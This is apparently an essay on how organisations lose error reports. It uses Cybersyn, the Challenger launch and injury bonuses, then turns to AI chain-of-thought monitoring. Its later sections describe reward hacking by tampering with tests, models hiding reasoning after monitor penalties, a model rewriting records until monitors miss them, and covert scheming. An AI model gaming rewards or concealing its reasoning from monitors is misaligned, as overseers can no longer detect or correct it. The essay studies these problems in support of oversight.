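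Between 1971 and 1973 Beer applied his ideas to Chile's nationalised industries. *Project Cybersyn* describes a program called Cyberstride that looked for unusual changes in figures from factories. In effect, it reported either that a factory was running normally or that something unusual was happening there. Warnings went first to the factory, which had a chance to solve the problem before anyone above it became involved. This protected the factory's independence and kept routine problems from reaching central management.

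Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar order. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task, and the system escalates to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The rule counts blocks regardless of severity, so one extremely dangerous attempt does not trigger it.

The evidence that Beer's design works is thin. The Chilean government that was using it fell in a military coup in 1973, and much of the other evidence comes from his own consulting. He wrote that he often found danger points that people had concealed "out of embarrassment or self-serving", because such points tend to produce noticeable signs, but he had no way to know how many he missed.

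### Telling a sound filter from suppression

The attendant who left cold readings out of the water-bath log and an engineer who sets a monitor's threshold both discard signals because of their content. It matters who sets the rule. The attendant set his own and would have had to answer for the cold readings, while the supervisor who relied on the log had no say. Anthropic's classifier avoids the most obvious form of this conflict of interest because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its way past the filter. But Anthropic still writes the default rules and benefits when its product interrupts people less.

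A sound rule also selects error signals by relevance, regardless of who looks bad as a result. For example, a hospital might delay its low-oxygen alarms by a few seconds so that dips that correct themselves don't set them off. This rule works the same way on well-run and badly run wards. If managers switched off the alarms only on understaffed nights, the wards would also be quieter, but the managers would be suppressing the alarms most likely to make them look bad.

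Someone should also check a sample of what the filter discards. Ten omitted readings from the water bath would be enough to expose the attendant, since every one would be below 36 °C. Rare errors are much harder to find this way. At the monitoring company's 0.1 per cent setting, a random check of 1,000 unflagged actions a day would find a harmful one about once every four and a half years. If the reviewers took their 1,000 from the 9,000 or so actions that scored just below the threshold, they would find one about every 18 days. They would still miss any harmful action that the monitor scored as completely harmless.

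Finally, filters should let through warnings of rare but severe faults, because the threshold for alerting people should depend on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. If missing an ordinary fault is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, people should be alerted once its probability reaches 5 per cent. If missing the loss of a customer's only database is 999 times as bad, they should be alerted at 0.1 per cent. Almost every alarm may be false at that threshold, so these alarms can be rare enough for people to take seriously only if they are reserved for the few actions that could do such damage.

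## How bad news is lost inside organisations

Few organisations have a written rule for which errors must reach the people in charge. Each person between a fault and the manager who could correct it decides what to pass on, and usually stands to gain or lose by the choice.

People may also disagree about what counts as an error. The clinic's manager wants every patient seen within ten days, but a surgeon there may think minor cases should wait three weeks so that urgent ones can go first. She would count a twelve-day wait for a minor case as an error, but he wouldn't. If he doesn't mention it, she loses an error signal even though he doesn't think he is hiding anything.

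### Losses that multiply

The economist Gordon Tullock, quoted on the economics website Econlib, claimed that error grows exponentially with the number of people who relay a message. If each handover passes on a share α of the information it receives, the share left after n handovers is αⁿ. After six handovers that each pass on half, 1.6 per cent is left. Even if each passes on 90 per cent, only 53 per cent is left.

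Control also depends on the orders sent back down in response to reports. Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials distort the orders they receive as well as the reports they send, interpreting each order to their own benefit when they turn it into instructions for subordinates. If reports go up through six handovers and orders come down through another six, and 90 per cent of the information gets through each handover, about 28 per cent is left at the end.

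Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used a similar multiplication to explain why firms can't grow indefinitely. A manager can attend to only so much, so some control is lost at each level, and a bigger firm needs more levels. In a firm with 15,625 front-line workers, a report needs six handovers to reach the top if every manager has five subordinates, but only three if every manager has 25. If each handover passes on 90 per cent of the information, 53 per cent reaches the top after six handovers and 73 per cent after three. But a manager with 25 subordinates may take in less from each. If the share passed on at each handover in the flatter firm falls below 81 per cent, less information reaches the top than in the taller one.

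The multiplication assumes that every level loses the same share, that nobody further up can restore what a lower level dropped, and that all parts of a message are equally important. The last assumption is the weakest. A matron who leaves out 90 per cent of a ward's paperwork but keeps the one serious incident has summarised it well, yet the model counts the omission as a heavy loss. Some kinds of information also pass between levels with less loss than others. In data from 215 departments, managers' control over measured output passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next.

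Calvo et al. show that the height of a hierarchy doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but may limit it if they can. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) used a simulation to argue that every hierarchical organisation is bound to become uncontrollable. Unlike Williamson's model, theirs let the quality of communication between levels change over time. They called their claim a conjecture, and a simulation can show only that such a decline is plausible under its own rules.

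In Tullock's arithmetic, each handover loses some information, whereas Downs was more concerned with bias. If six managers in turn each adjust a project's expected finishing date by a week, and each is as likely to move it later as earlier, the adjustments partly cancel and the final date is typically about two and a half weeks out, in either direction. If all six move it earlier because an early date pleases the person above, the final date is six weeks too early. Downs thought that distortions often accumulate in this second way, so that people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. He offered this as a hypothesis, without measurements, in a summary of the theory he later published as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

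### Reluctance to carry bad news

Psychologists have better evidence for the first step in Downs's account, that people prefer not to deliver bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to know whether the badness of the news was enough by itself to keep people silent, so they designed their experiment to exclude other reasons, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious punishment for telling.

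*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a test of this reluctance outside the laboratory. Researchers left postcards with welcome or unwelcome messages, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The finders did not know the recipient and had little reason to fear the recipient's anger. In every city except Madrid, they still returned more of the welcome cards, but only when the message was important. The same reluctance would be particularly harmful in an organisation, because it would hold back important bad news rather than trivial bad news.

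It is less clear why people hold back bad news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine they had glimpsed the exam mark of a close friend who needed 75 per cent to graduate on time. In the scenario, the friend then asked, in person or by text or email, whether they knew the result. On a seven-point scale, students' average reluctance to tell was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. The 309 students in the main analysis were about equally reluctant whichever way the friend asked.

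The students' reluctance to tell the friend was most strongly linked to a fear of causing distress. Fear of blame had a much weaker link, and fear of making a bad impression had no significant one. But the calculation included students with good news as well as bad, and hardly anyone with good news would fear causing distress. Part of the strong link may therefore only reflect whether a student had good or bad news.

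An earlier experiment that measured people's actual behaviour suggested the opposite. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 165 women each gave good or bad news to another woman while researchers timed their responses. They were reluctant to give bad news to both friends and strangers, which fits concern for their own image better than concern for the other person's feelings. People may well attribute kinder motives to themselves when they imagine a conversation than they show in a real one.

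An engineer may keep a problem from his manager to protect his own standing or because the manager has had a bad week. Concern about standing is reasonable, since Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu found in 2019 that people tend to dislike the bearer of bad news even when that person did nothing to cause it. The news often spreads anyway, but messengers tell uninvolved third parties more readily than the person it concerns, so an engineer's colleagues may know about a fault before the manager with the budget to fix it does.

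Unlike a boss, a friend, a stranger or the owner of a lost postcard has no power over the messenger's career. *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* comes closer to the workplace with a scenario study of 275 students, in which the gap between their willingness to pass on good news and bad changed with how much they depended on the recipient. Trust may matter too. In laboratory experiments in 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts linked the filtering of information sent upward to low trust in the superior. Students in a laboratory don't risk their livelihoods, so these experiments establish that the reluctance exists but can't be used to estimate what share of its bad news a hospital loses.

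### Agreement, power and rules

Managers can also cause bad news to be lost without asking anyone to keep quiet. The economist Canice Prendergast modelled this in a 1993 paper on "yes men". A manager who can't measure a subordinate's work directly may judge it by comparing his conclusions with her own opinion, which gives him a reason to find out what she thinks and repeat it.

Suppose a pump is as likely to be faulty as sound. A manager's impression of it is right 70 per cent of the time, and an engineer's independent test is right 80 per cent of the time. If the engineer reports his result honestly, he will agree with her 62 per cent of the time. If he repeats her opinion instead, he will always agree with her, but his report will be right only 70 per cent of the time and she will learn nothing from it. If she rewards agreement, he will earn more for the less accurate report.

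She also becomes too confident when the second judge repeats the first, because she cannot tell repetition from independent agreement. If two independent judges of this quality both call the pump sound, the chance that it is sound is 90 per cent. If the second is only repeating the first, the chance is still 70 per cent.

Paying the engineer the same whatever he reports removes his reason to flatter, but also his reason to run the test. Prendergast's model centres on this trade-off between honesty and effort. The problem of flattery arises wherever a superior has little except her own opinion to judge by. Econlib presents it as a weakness of government, where no profit or loss shows whose work was good, but plenty of work inside profitable companies is also judged mainly by a superior's opinion.

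A manager also needs a reason to want the truth. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who applied cybernetics to government, thought that power weakens this reason. He described power as being able to go without learning and not suffer for it. The clinic's manager doesn't wait for appointments herself, so if the waiting time doubles, her patients feel it at once, but she may not feel it until somebody above her asks. Wiener had complained similarly about rich people in large societies, whose money protects them from the correction a villager would face.

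Dan Davies, a writer on economics and management who draws on Beer, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that cuts decision-makers off from the people their decisions affect. Typically a rule or a computer system makes the decision, and the people affected can't reach anyone who can change it. At the clinic, the booking software might cancel the referral of any patient who misses one phone call. Patients complain to the receptionist, but she can't override the rule and has no form for passing complaints on, and the person who wrote the rule never meets patients.

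This clinic loses every complaint, including mild and mistaken ones, without anyone hiding them, so this is filtering rather than suppression in the strict sense. It can still suit the people in charge, because it spares them both the complaints and the blame. A clinic that discovered the problem and kept the arrangement for that reason would be suppressing complaints.

### The warning before the Challenger launch

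On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have refused if they had known all the facts.

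In this loop, the engineers who examined used boosters were the sensors, soot or erosion on an O-ring was the error signal, and the senior NASA officials who could postpone a launch were the regulator. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, was at Level IV of NASA's reporting chain. Its reports went to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center (Level III), then to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich (Level II), and finally to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight (Level I). With only three handovers, a chain that passed on 90 per cent of the information each time would have delivered 73 per cent of it.

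Most of the warning about the O-rings was lost long before the eve of the launch. Since December 1982, NASA had classed them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after the main seal failed in a nozzle joint on an earlier flight, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

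Aldrich later identified several ways the information could have reached him. Projects had to log every flight anomaly and send it through his office before closing it, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it. One flight review gave figures for the erosion and expressed limited concern. A later one referred back to that review, and subsequent reviews noted only that erosion had occurred again and was not of concern. NASA headquarters and Marshall discussed the joints directly in the summer of 1985, without going through him. The money for new test casings did not go through his budget either.

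On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26 °F (−3 °C). The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and that flight had leaked the most soot past a seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that pressing a cold O-ring into a gap was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 °F.

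Marshall's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He also pointed to 24 successful flights under the existing rules. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if every launch had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row.

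Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Marshall's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

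Lund told the Commission that the roles had switched. In an ordinary review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening its staff felt they had to prove that the seal would fail, which nobody could have done. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that any proof that every seal would fail would have been wrong, because five of them didn't. Under the rule that sets alarm thresholds by the harm each mistake would do, if losing a shuttle is 999 times as bad as a postponement, a one in a thousand chance of losing it justifies waiting. Asking for proof raised that threshold from near zero to near certainty, while Boisjoly admitted that he had no data to quantify his fear.

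The warning shrank as it moved away from the engineers:

| Who | Role | What he knew before launch about Thiokol's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and colleagues | Thiokol engineers | The seals might not work in the cold, so NASA should not launch below 53 °F |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Marshall managers in the launch chain | The engineers' objection and their company's reversal |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching, but everyone had now agreed |
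| Aldrich | Level II | Nothing |
| Moore | Level I | Nothing |

Reinartz could have passed the warning on early. After a first call at 5.45 p.m., his deputy, Judson Lovingood, suggested alerting Aldrich because he had understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. Reinartz had understood the same call to be raising questions that needed looking into, and he told the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the later conference, so no independent observer could raise the warning either.

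The reversal resembles the yes-man model in that Thiokol's managers gave their final answer after learning what their customer thought. Hardy had made his support depend on Thiokol's judgement. Lucas was then told that both Thiokol and Marshall's most knowledgeable people supported launching, but Thiokol had changed its position under pressure from Marshall.

Mason testified that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him, and Boisjoly accepted that managers have the right to overrule an engineer. The Commission still concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

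### Concealed or accepted?

The Commission's account is about blocked communication. It criticised an apparent tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and solve them internally instead of passing them on. It also said that NASA minimised the trouble with the joint in briefings and reports as it grew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the people working on the boosters knew about the damage to the O-rings and had gradually come to interpret it as an acceptable risk. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the managers who failed to pass on the warnings weren't concealing a danger, because they no longer saw one.

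Much of the Commission's own evidence fits Vaughan's reading. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts Thiokol engineers' testimony that they had been discussing problems with the joints for years. The Commission found that Marshall's project managers believed there was ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings, provided the joint passed a leak check at a set pressure. Even Boisjoly saw a reason to keep flying in normal conditions, because he expected the backup O-ring to hold during the first 170 thousandths of a second after ignition. That night he objected that cold could slow the seal beyond that period.

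The most telling evidence is a call Mulloy made to Aldrich at about 11.30 p.m., after Thiokol's reversal. He reported that high seas were driving back the ships that were to collect the used boosters, and that NASA might lose the parachutes. He didn't mention the O-rings. Someone trying to protect the launch date at any cost would hardly have raised a different reason for delay. Mulloy had to discuss the recovery weather because it was outside a written launch guideline, but no guideline covered the temperature of the joints. He told the Commission that he had regarded the O-ring question as a Level III issue that his level had resolved, and that he still did.

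Other facts are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Lovingood, who worked in the same organisation under the same rules, thought Aldrich should hear of the objection. A contractor's recommendation to stop a launch was unusual, since Lund said he had never before had to prove that the boosters weren't ready. Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA had known about the erosion and that the readiness record would show it, but the Commission found no mention of it in the several inches of papers for this flight. Lucas and the launch director said they would have objected or refused to launch if they had known what the engineers thought. They said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done that night.

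Counting lost reports would not detect the failure Vaughan describes, as a small change to the clinic example shows. Demand still adds a day to the wait each month, and the manager still cuts the wait by half the reported error. But after each month without obvious harm, she relaxes her target, moving it a tenth of the way towards the current wait. The error settles at about 1.7 days, slightly better than the 2 days with a fixed target, while the target and the wait both rise by two days a year indefinitely. Every report is accurate and on time, but the growing wait doesn't show up in the error because the target rises with it.

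Before January 1986, people recorded the O-ring damage, discussed it and waived the launch constraint openly enough to leave a paper trail, but the label they gave the damage kept it out of the procedures that would have alerted their superiors. "Suppression" is therefore the wrong word for most of what happened in that period. It better describes the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers gave a clear warning, their managers withdrew it after the customer objected, and Marshall's managers passed on either the reversal or nothing. Even then, it is difficult to tell whether the managers acted under pressure or from sincere belief, because a manager who is sure that a warning is mistaken will also find it unwelcome.

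The two explanations predict different results from a better reporting channel. A direct line from Boisjoly to Aldrich on 27 January 1986 would have given somebody who could stop the launch a specific objection. The same line in 1985 might have carried another report of erosion, marked "not of concern".

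## What happens when error reports are penalised

A hospital that wants fewer drug errors might cut a ward's budget for each error its staff report. The staff can protect their budget equally well by making fewer errors or by reporting fewer of them.

Suppose the ward has 100 errors a year and staff report 80 per cent of them, giving 80 reports. After the cuts begin, the number of reports falls to 40. The ward may now have 50 errors, with staff still reporting 80 per cent, or it may still have 100, with staff reporting only 40 per cent. Any count of reports is ambiguous in this way, but a penalty makes the ambiguity worse by giving staff a reason to report a smaller share of errors. Withholding reports also lowers the count more per error than preventing errors does. Preventing five errors removes four reports on average, because staff would have reported only 80 per cent of them, while keeping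 quiet about five errors they would have reported removes all five.

In the 1970s, two writers stated this problem as general laws. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to measure. Goodhart's law implies that the ward's reports will stop tracking errors. Campbell's law implies that the ward's work will also suffer, because nurses who hide errors from their manager can't easily discuss them with each other. Neither law specifies how large these effects will be, and some measures stay reliable under considerable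 pressure.

### Injury-free bonuses

Some employers pay workers a bonus when their team records few injuries. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), called these schemes rate-based and contrasted them with behaviour-based schemes, which reward actions such as recommending a safety improvement. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*, an estimated 25 per cent of American manufacturers had incentive schemes of some kind.

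Some of the 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed thought that rate-based schemes might discourage reporting. Several said that workers may keep quiet about a minor or easily hidden injury to protect a fairly large reward (Insurance Journal, 2012). These are informed opinions, and GAO found little definitive research to test them.

The experts' conditions amount to comparing the cost of hiding an injury with the cost of preventing it. Suppose each reported injury costs a team $100 in lost bonus. Preventing an injury takes $60 of extra care. If the team would have reported only 80 per cent of injuries, that comes to $75 for each report avoided. Hiding a cut hand costs $20 in pain and inconvenience, so the team hides it. If an inspector finds a quarter of the hidden injuries and fines the team for each one, hiding costs $20 plus a quarter of the fine, and prevention becomes cheaper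 once the fine exceeds $220. A broken leg is almost impossible to hide, so the same bonus could lead the team to prevent broken legs while still hiding cut hands.

Hidden injuries also mislead people outside the company. GAO noted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, uses employers' injury records to decide where to direct its enforcement. A factory that hides injuries may therefore escape an inspection that a factory with accurate records would receive. According to ENR, GAO recommended that inspectors interview workers when they audit the records. Interviews give inspectors a second source, although a worker who has hidden an injury to keep a bonus may also hide it from an inspector.

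Insurers dispute that the problem is widespread. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Insurers to OSHA* quotes Halprin, who reported that his company's clients had 59 per cent fewer catastrophic injury claims, meaning those above $475,000, than actuaries expected. He concluded that the United States has no pervasive intentional under-reporting. He has a commercial interest in the question, and his clients may have been unusually safe before they adopted any scheme. Still, very expensive injuries are a good measure because they are hard to conceal. If they did fall by 59 per cent, the workplaces probably became safer, but workers may still have left minor injuries unreported. If all injuries fell in the same proportion, a factory that used to send in 80 reports should now send in about 33. If it sent in only ten, that would suggest workers were hiding some injuries.

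### Penalising a model's reasoning

AI developers face the same choice when a monitor reads a model's chain of thought. Much of a reasoning model's training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. Models often write out these plans before acting on them, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can flag them.

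If developers try to discourage cheating by subtracting points whenever the monitor raises a flag, a model can avoid the deduction either by not cheating or by not writing anything the monitor recognises. The second option lets it keep the points that cheating earns.

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they penalised reasoning that a monitor had flagged as cheating. Flagged reasoning became rarer, but cheating continued in a form the monitor could not detect. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, summarised the finding as showing that training against such a monitor "can cause obfuscated CoTs" (chains of thought). The experiment does not establish that every penalty has this effect, but it does show that fewer flags do not prove better behaviour.

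Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's reasoning is informative because training usually scores only the final answer. The reasoning is under no direct pressure to look good, so it may contain things that would lose points in the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares this reasoning to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. Confidential reporting lines in hospitals similarly depend on staff being able to report errors without being punished.

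Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model might write down its plans. A hard task may require it, because in the usual design of language model any long chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point. The model may also tend to write down its plans on easier tasks that don't require it. A penalty can remove this tendency without harming the model's performance, but removing reasoning that a task requires should make the model worse at that task.

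"Chain of Thought Monitorability" describes reading a model's reasoning as a fragile opportunity for oversight. It recommends that developers measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. For example, if the reasoning became less informative partway through training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let users report problems, but developers worried about their reputation might start training the reasoning to look safe.

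### Pressure that spreads from answers to reasoning

Baker and colleagues had proposed that developers avoid the problem by penalising only a model's actions and answers. Drori and colleagues tested this on three small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the penalties still affected the models' reasoning.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model a question and a hint that contained the answer. The correct answer was random, so the model could score well only by using the hint. The researchers deducted points if the model mentioned the hint in its final answer. They never penalised its reasoning, but the model also mentioned the hint much less often there, while continuing to use it.

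Drori and colleagues traced this to two causes. First, the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one may change the other. Second, the model writes its answer after its reasoning, so reasoning that looks safe tends to lead to an answer that looks safe. That answer earns a higher score, which reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The researchers had separate models write the reasoning and the answer, and changed the training so that reasoning earned no credit for making the answer look safe. They reported that the two changes together largely solved the problem in two settings. In the third, the reasoning remained informative but the model's training score fell almost to zero.

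The researchers designed all three settings so that the model needed the penalised behaviour to complete the task. This made any concealment easy to measure, but it also left the model almost no honest way to complete the task and avoid the penalty. A factory would create a similar problem if it paid an injury-free bonus for work that nobody could do without getting hurt. The effect may be smaller where honest work can also earn the points. The researchers added that their results don't conflict with earlier findings that reasoning stays readable when a task requires it.

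### Accidental penalties in 2026

Developers can accidentally put training pressure on a model's reasoning. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let scoring programs read the model's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the exposure had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it had plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it.

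*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted three incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought, and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to search its past training for the same mistake and found that it had also made it. The mistake had gone unreported because nobody had searched for it.

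OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had done any damage, and Redwood Research assessed the results in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected scoring program had handled 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Giving the program the model's reasoning made no easily measured difference to its scores, and OpenAI's general measure of the reasoning's readability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer judged that these findings removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have raised.

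Training might still have suppressed rare but important statements. Suppose the model had revealed a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts and lost points each time. Training might have removed those few remarks and left the rest of the reasoning alone, barely changing a measure of general readability. The reviewer put the chance that the exposure had suppressed such remarks at about 3 per cent, and did not think this would make the model much more dangerous. But the remarks would have been among the most valuable error signals the training could produce. The reviewer also thought it very plausible that pressure on the model's answers, spreading to its reasoning, mattered more than the small share of accidental scoring. A company that fixed every bug behind the accidental scoring might therefore still lose these remarks.

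### Measuring whether reasoning is still informative

To find out whether training has damaged a model's reasoning as an error signal, developers need a measure other than the number of flags. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two that are easy to apply: legibility (how easily a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer is written out). Monitorability is the broader property of how well a monitor can predict what a model is doing. OpenAI's 2025 study measured it with 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Some evaluations change one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can use the reasoning to explain the change in the model's behaviour. Others record independently whether the model cheated and compare that with the monitor's prediction.

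OpenAI found most leading models fairly monitorable. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that read only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found improvements during a similar kind of training, though they depended on the training data and did not simply follow gains in ability.

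Controllability, a related measure, is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already, so concealment should also be harder to teach to a model that can barely control its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study of more than 13 models in which scores ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, mostly below 10. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

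That reassurance lasted about six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Forkast reported that Astra's controllability score was 60.9 per cent, against 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra's monitorability had decreased and that the model was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and OpenAI stressed that its findings about evasion came largely from such tests. However, the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reported lower monitorability on the standard evaluations.

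The same overview reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could have misbehaved half as often, or just as often if the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI has other evidence for improvement. In tests that simulated web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions, which testers can detect without reading any reasoning. The true reduction is probably somewhere between zero and half, but it can't be calculated from the flag counts alone.

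Penalties may not have caused the decline in Astra's signal. Astra uses a looped design that repeatedly passes information through the same network layers, which could let it do more reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues had warned that new designs might have this effect. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's overview does not separate the effects of design, training and greater ability, so although Astra is evidence that the signal has weakened, it does not show that penalties were the cause.

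OpenAI has since made monitorability part of its decisions about training and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, and introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Drori and colleagues had asked developers to explain in any safety case how they had kept penalties on answers from spreading to the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's evaluation datasets and the code for its main score, so outsiders can run some of the monitorability evaluations themselves.

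### When a penalty improves behaviour

Penalties and corrective training can reduce misbehaviour as well as hide it. Korbak and colleagues conceded that supervising a model's reasoning might substantially improve its behaviour, and that a developer could reasonably accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor in return for a large improvement.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that seems to have helped. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, taught two models to read and reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. OpenAI warned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, so they could have behaved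 better partly because they knew they were being tested. This training also differs from penalising a model when a monitor catches it, because it teaches the model what to do.

A small calculation shows when a deduction alone should work. Suppose a coding model earns one point for passing its tests. Honest work passes 30 per cent of the time and cheating always passes. The monitor flags 90 per cent of open cheating, 10 per cent of concealed cheating and, by mistake, 1 per cent of honest work. The table gives the average score for each kind of behaviour:

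| Behaviour | No penalty | 1 point per flag | 10 points per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Open cheating | 1.00 | 0.10 | −8.00 |
| Concealed cheating | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A one-point penalty makes open cheating worse than honest work but leaves concealed cheating far ahead of both. A ten-point penalty puts honest work first. In general, honest work beats concealed cheating when

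penalty > extra points from cheating / (share of concealed cheating flagged − share of honest work flagged)

Here the penalty must exceed 0.7 / 0.09, or about 7.8 points. Above 30 points, the expected penalty from false alarms would exceed the reward for honest work, and the model would do better to attempt nothing. If the monitor flagged only 2 per cent of concealed cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 70 points, which is well above that limit. With these figures, the monitor has to catch at least 3.3 per cent of concealed cheating for any penalty to make honest work the best choice.

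The calculation treats that share as fixed, but training against a monitor tends to lower it. Anthropic tested something similar by having Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacking to make them harder to detect. When the model had one attempt at each record, the monitoring still rated all of them as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent fell below that rating. This drop is a good reason not to train against the monitoring. Anthropic does not do so, and therefore considered the second test unrealistically harsh.

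A developer can reduce what a model gains by cheating. When early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive or unauthorised actions, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such actions. These tasks gave points only for avoiding the bad behaviour and none for finishing the job, so the model gained nothing by doing the same things covertly. A model can also lose points by concealing its reasoning if it needs to write out the steps to solve a hard problem, but it would lose fewer if its design allowed more reasoning inside the network.

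Even with a well-chosen penalty, the developer needs a second measure to find out which way the model responded. For this reason, Anthropic trains on one set of tasks, tries out remedies on another and keeps its monitoring and audits out of both. The separation isn't perfect, because engineers act on what the monitoring finds. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that if developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix loopholes, they can put pressure on the model's reasoning over successive training runs, even if nobody trains against the monitor directly.

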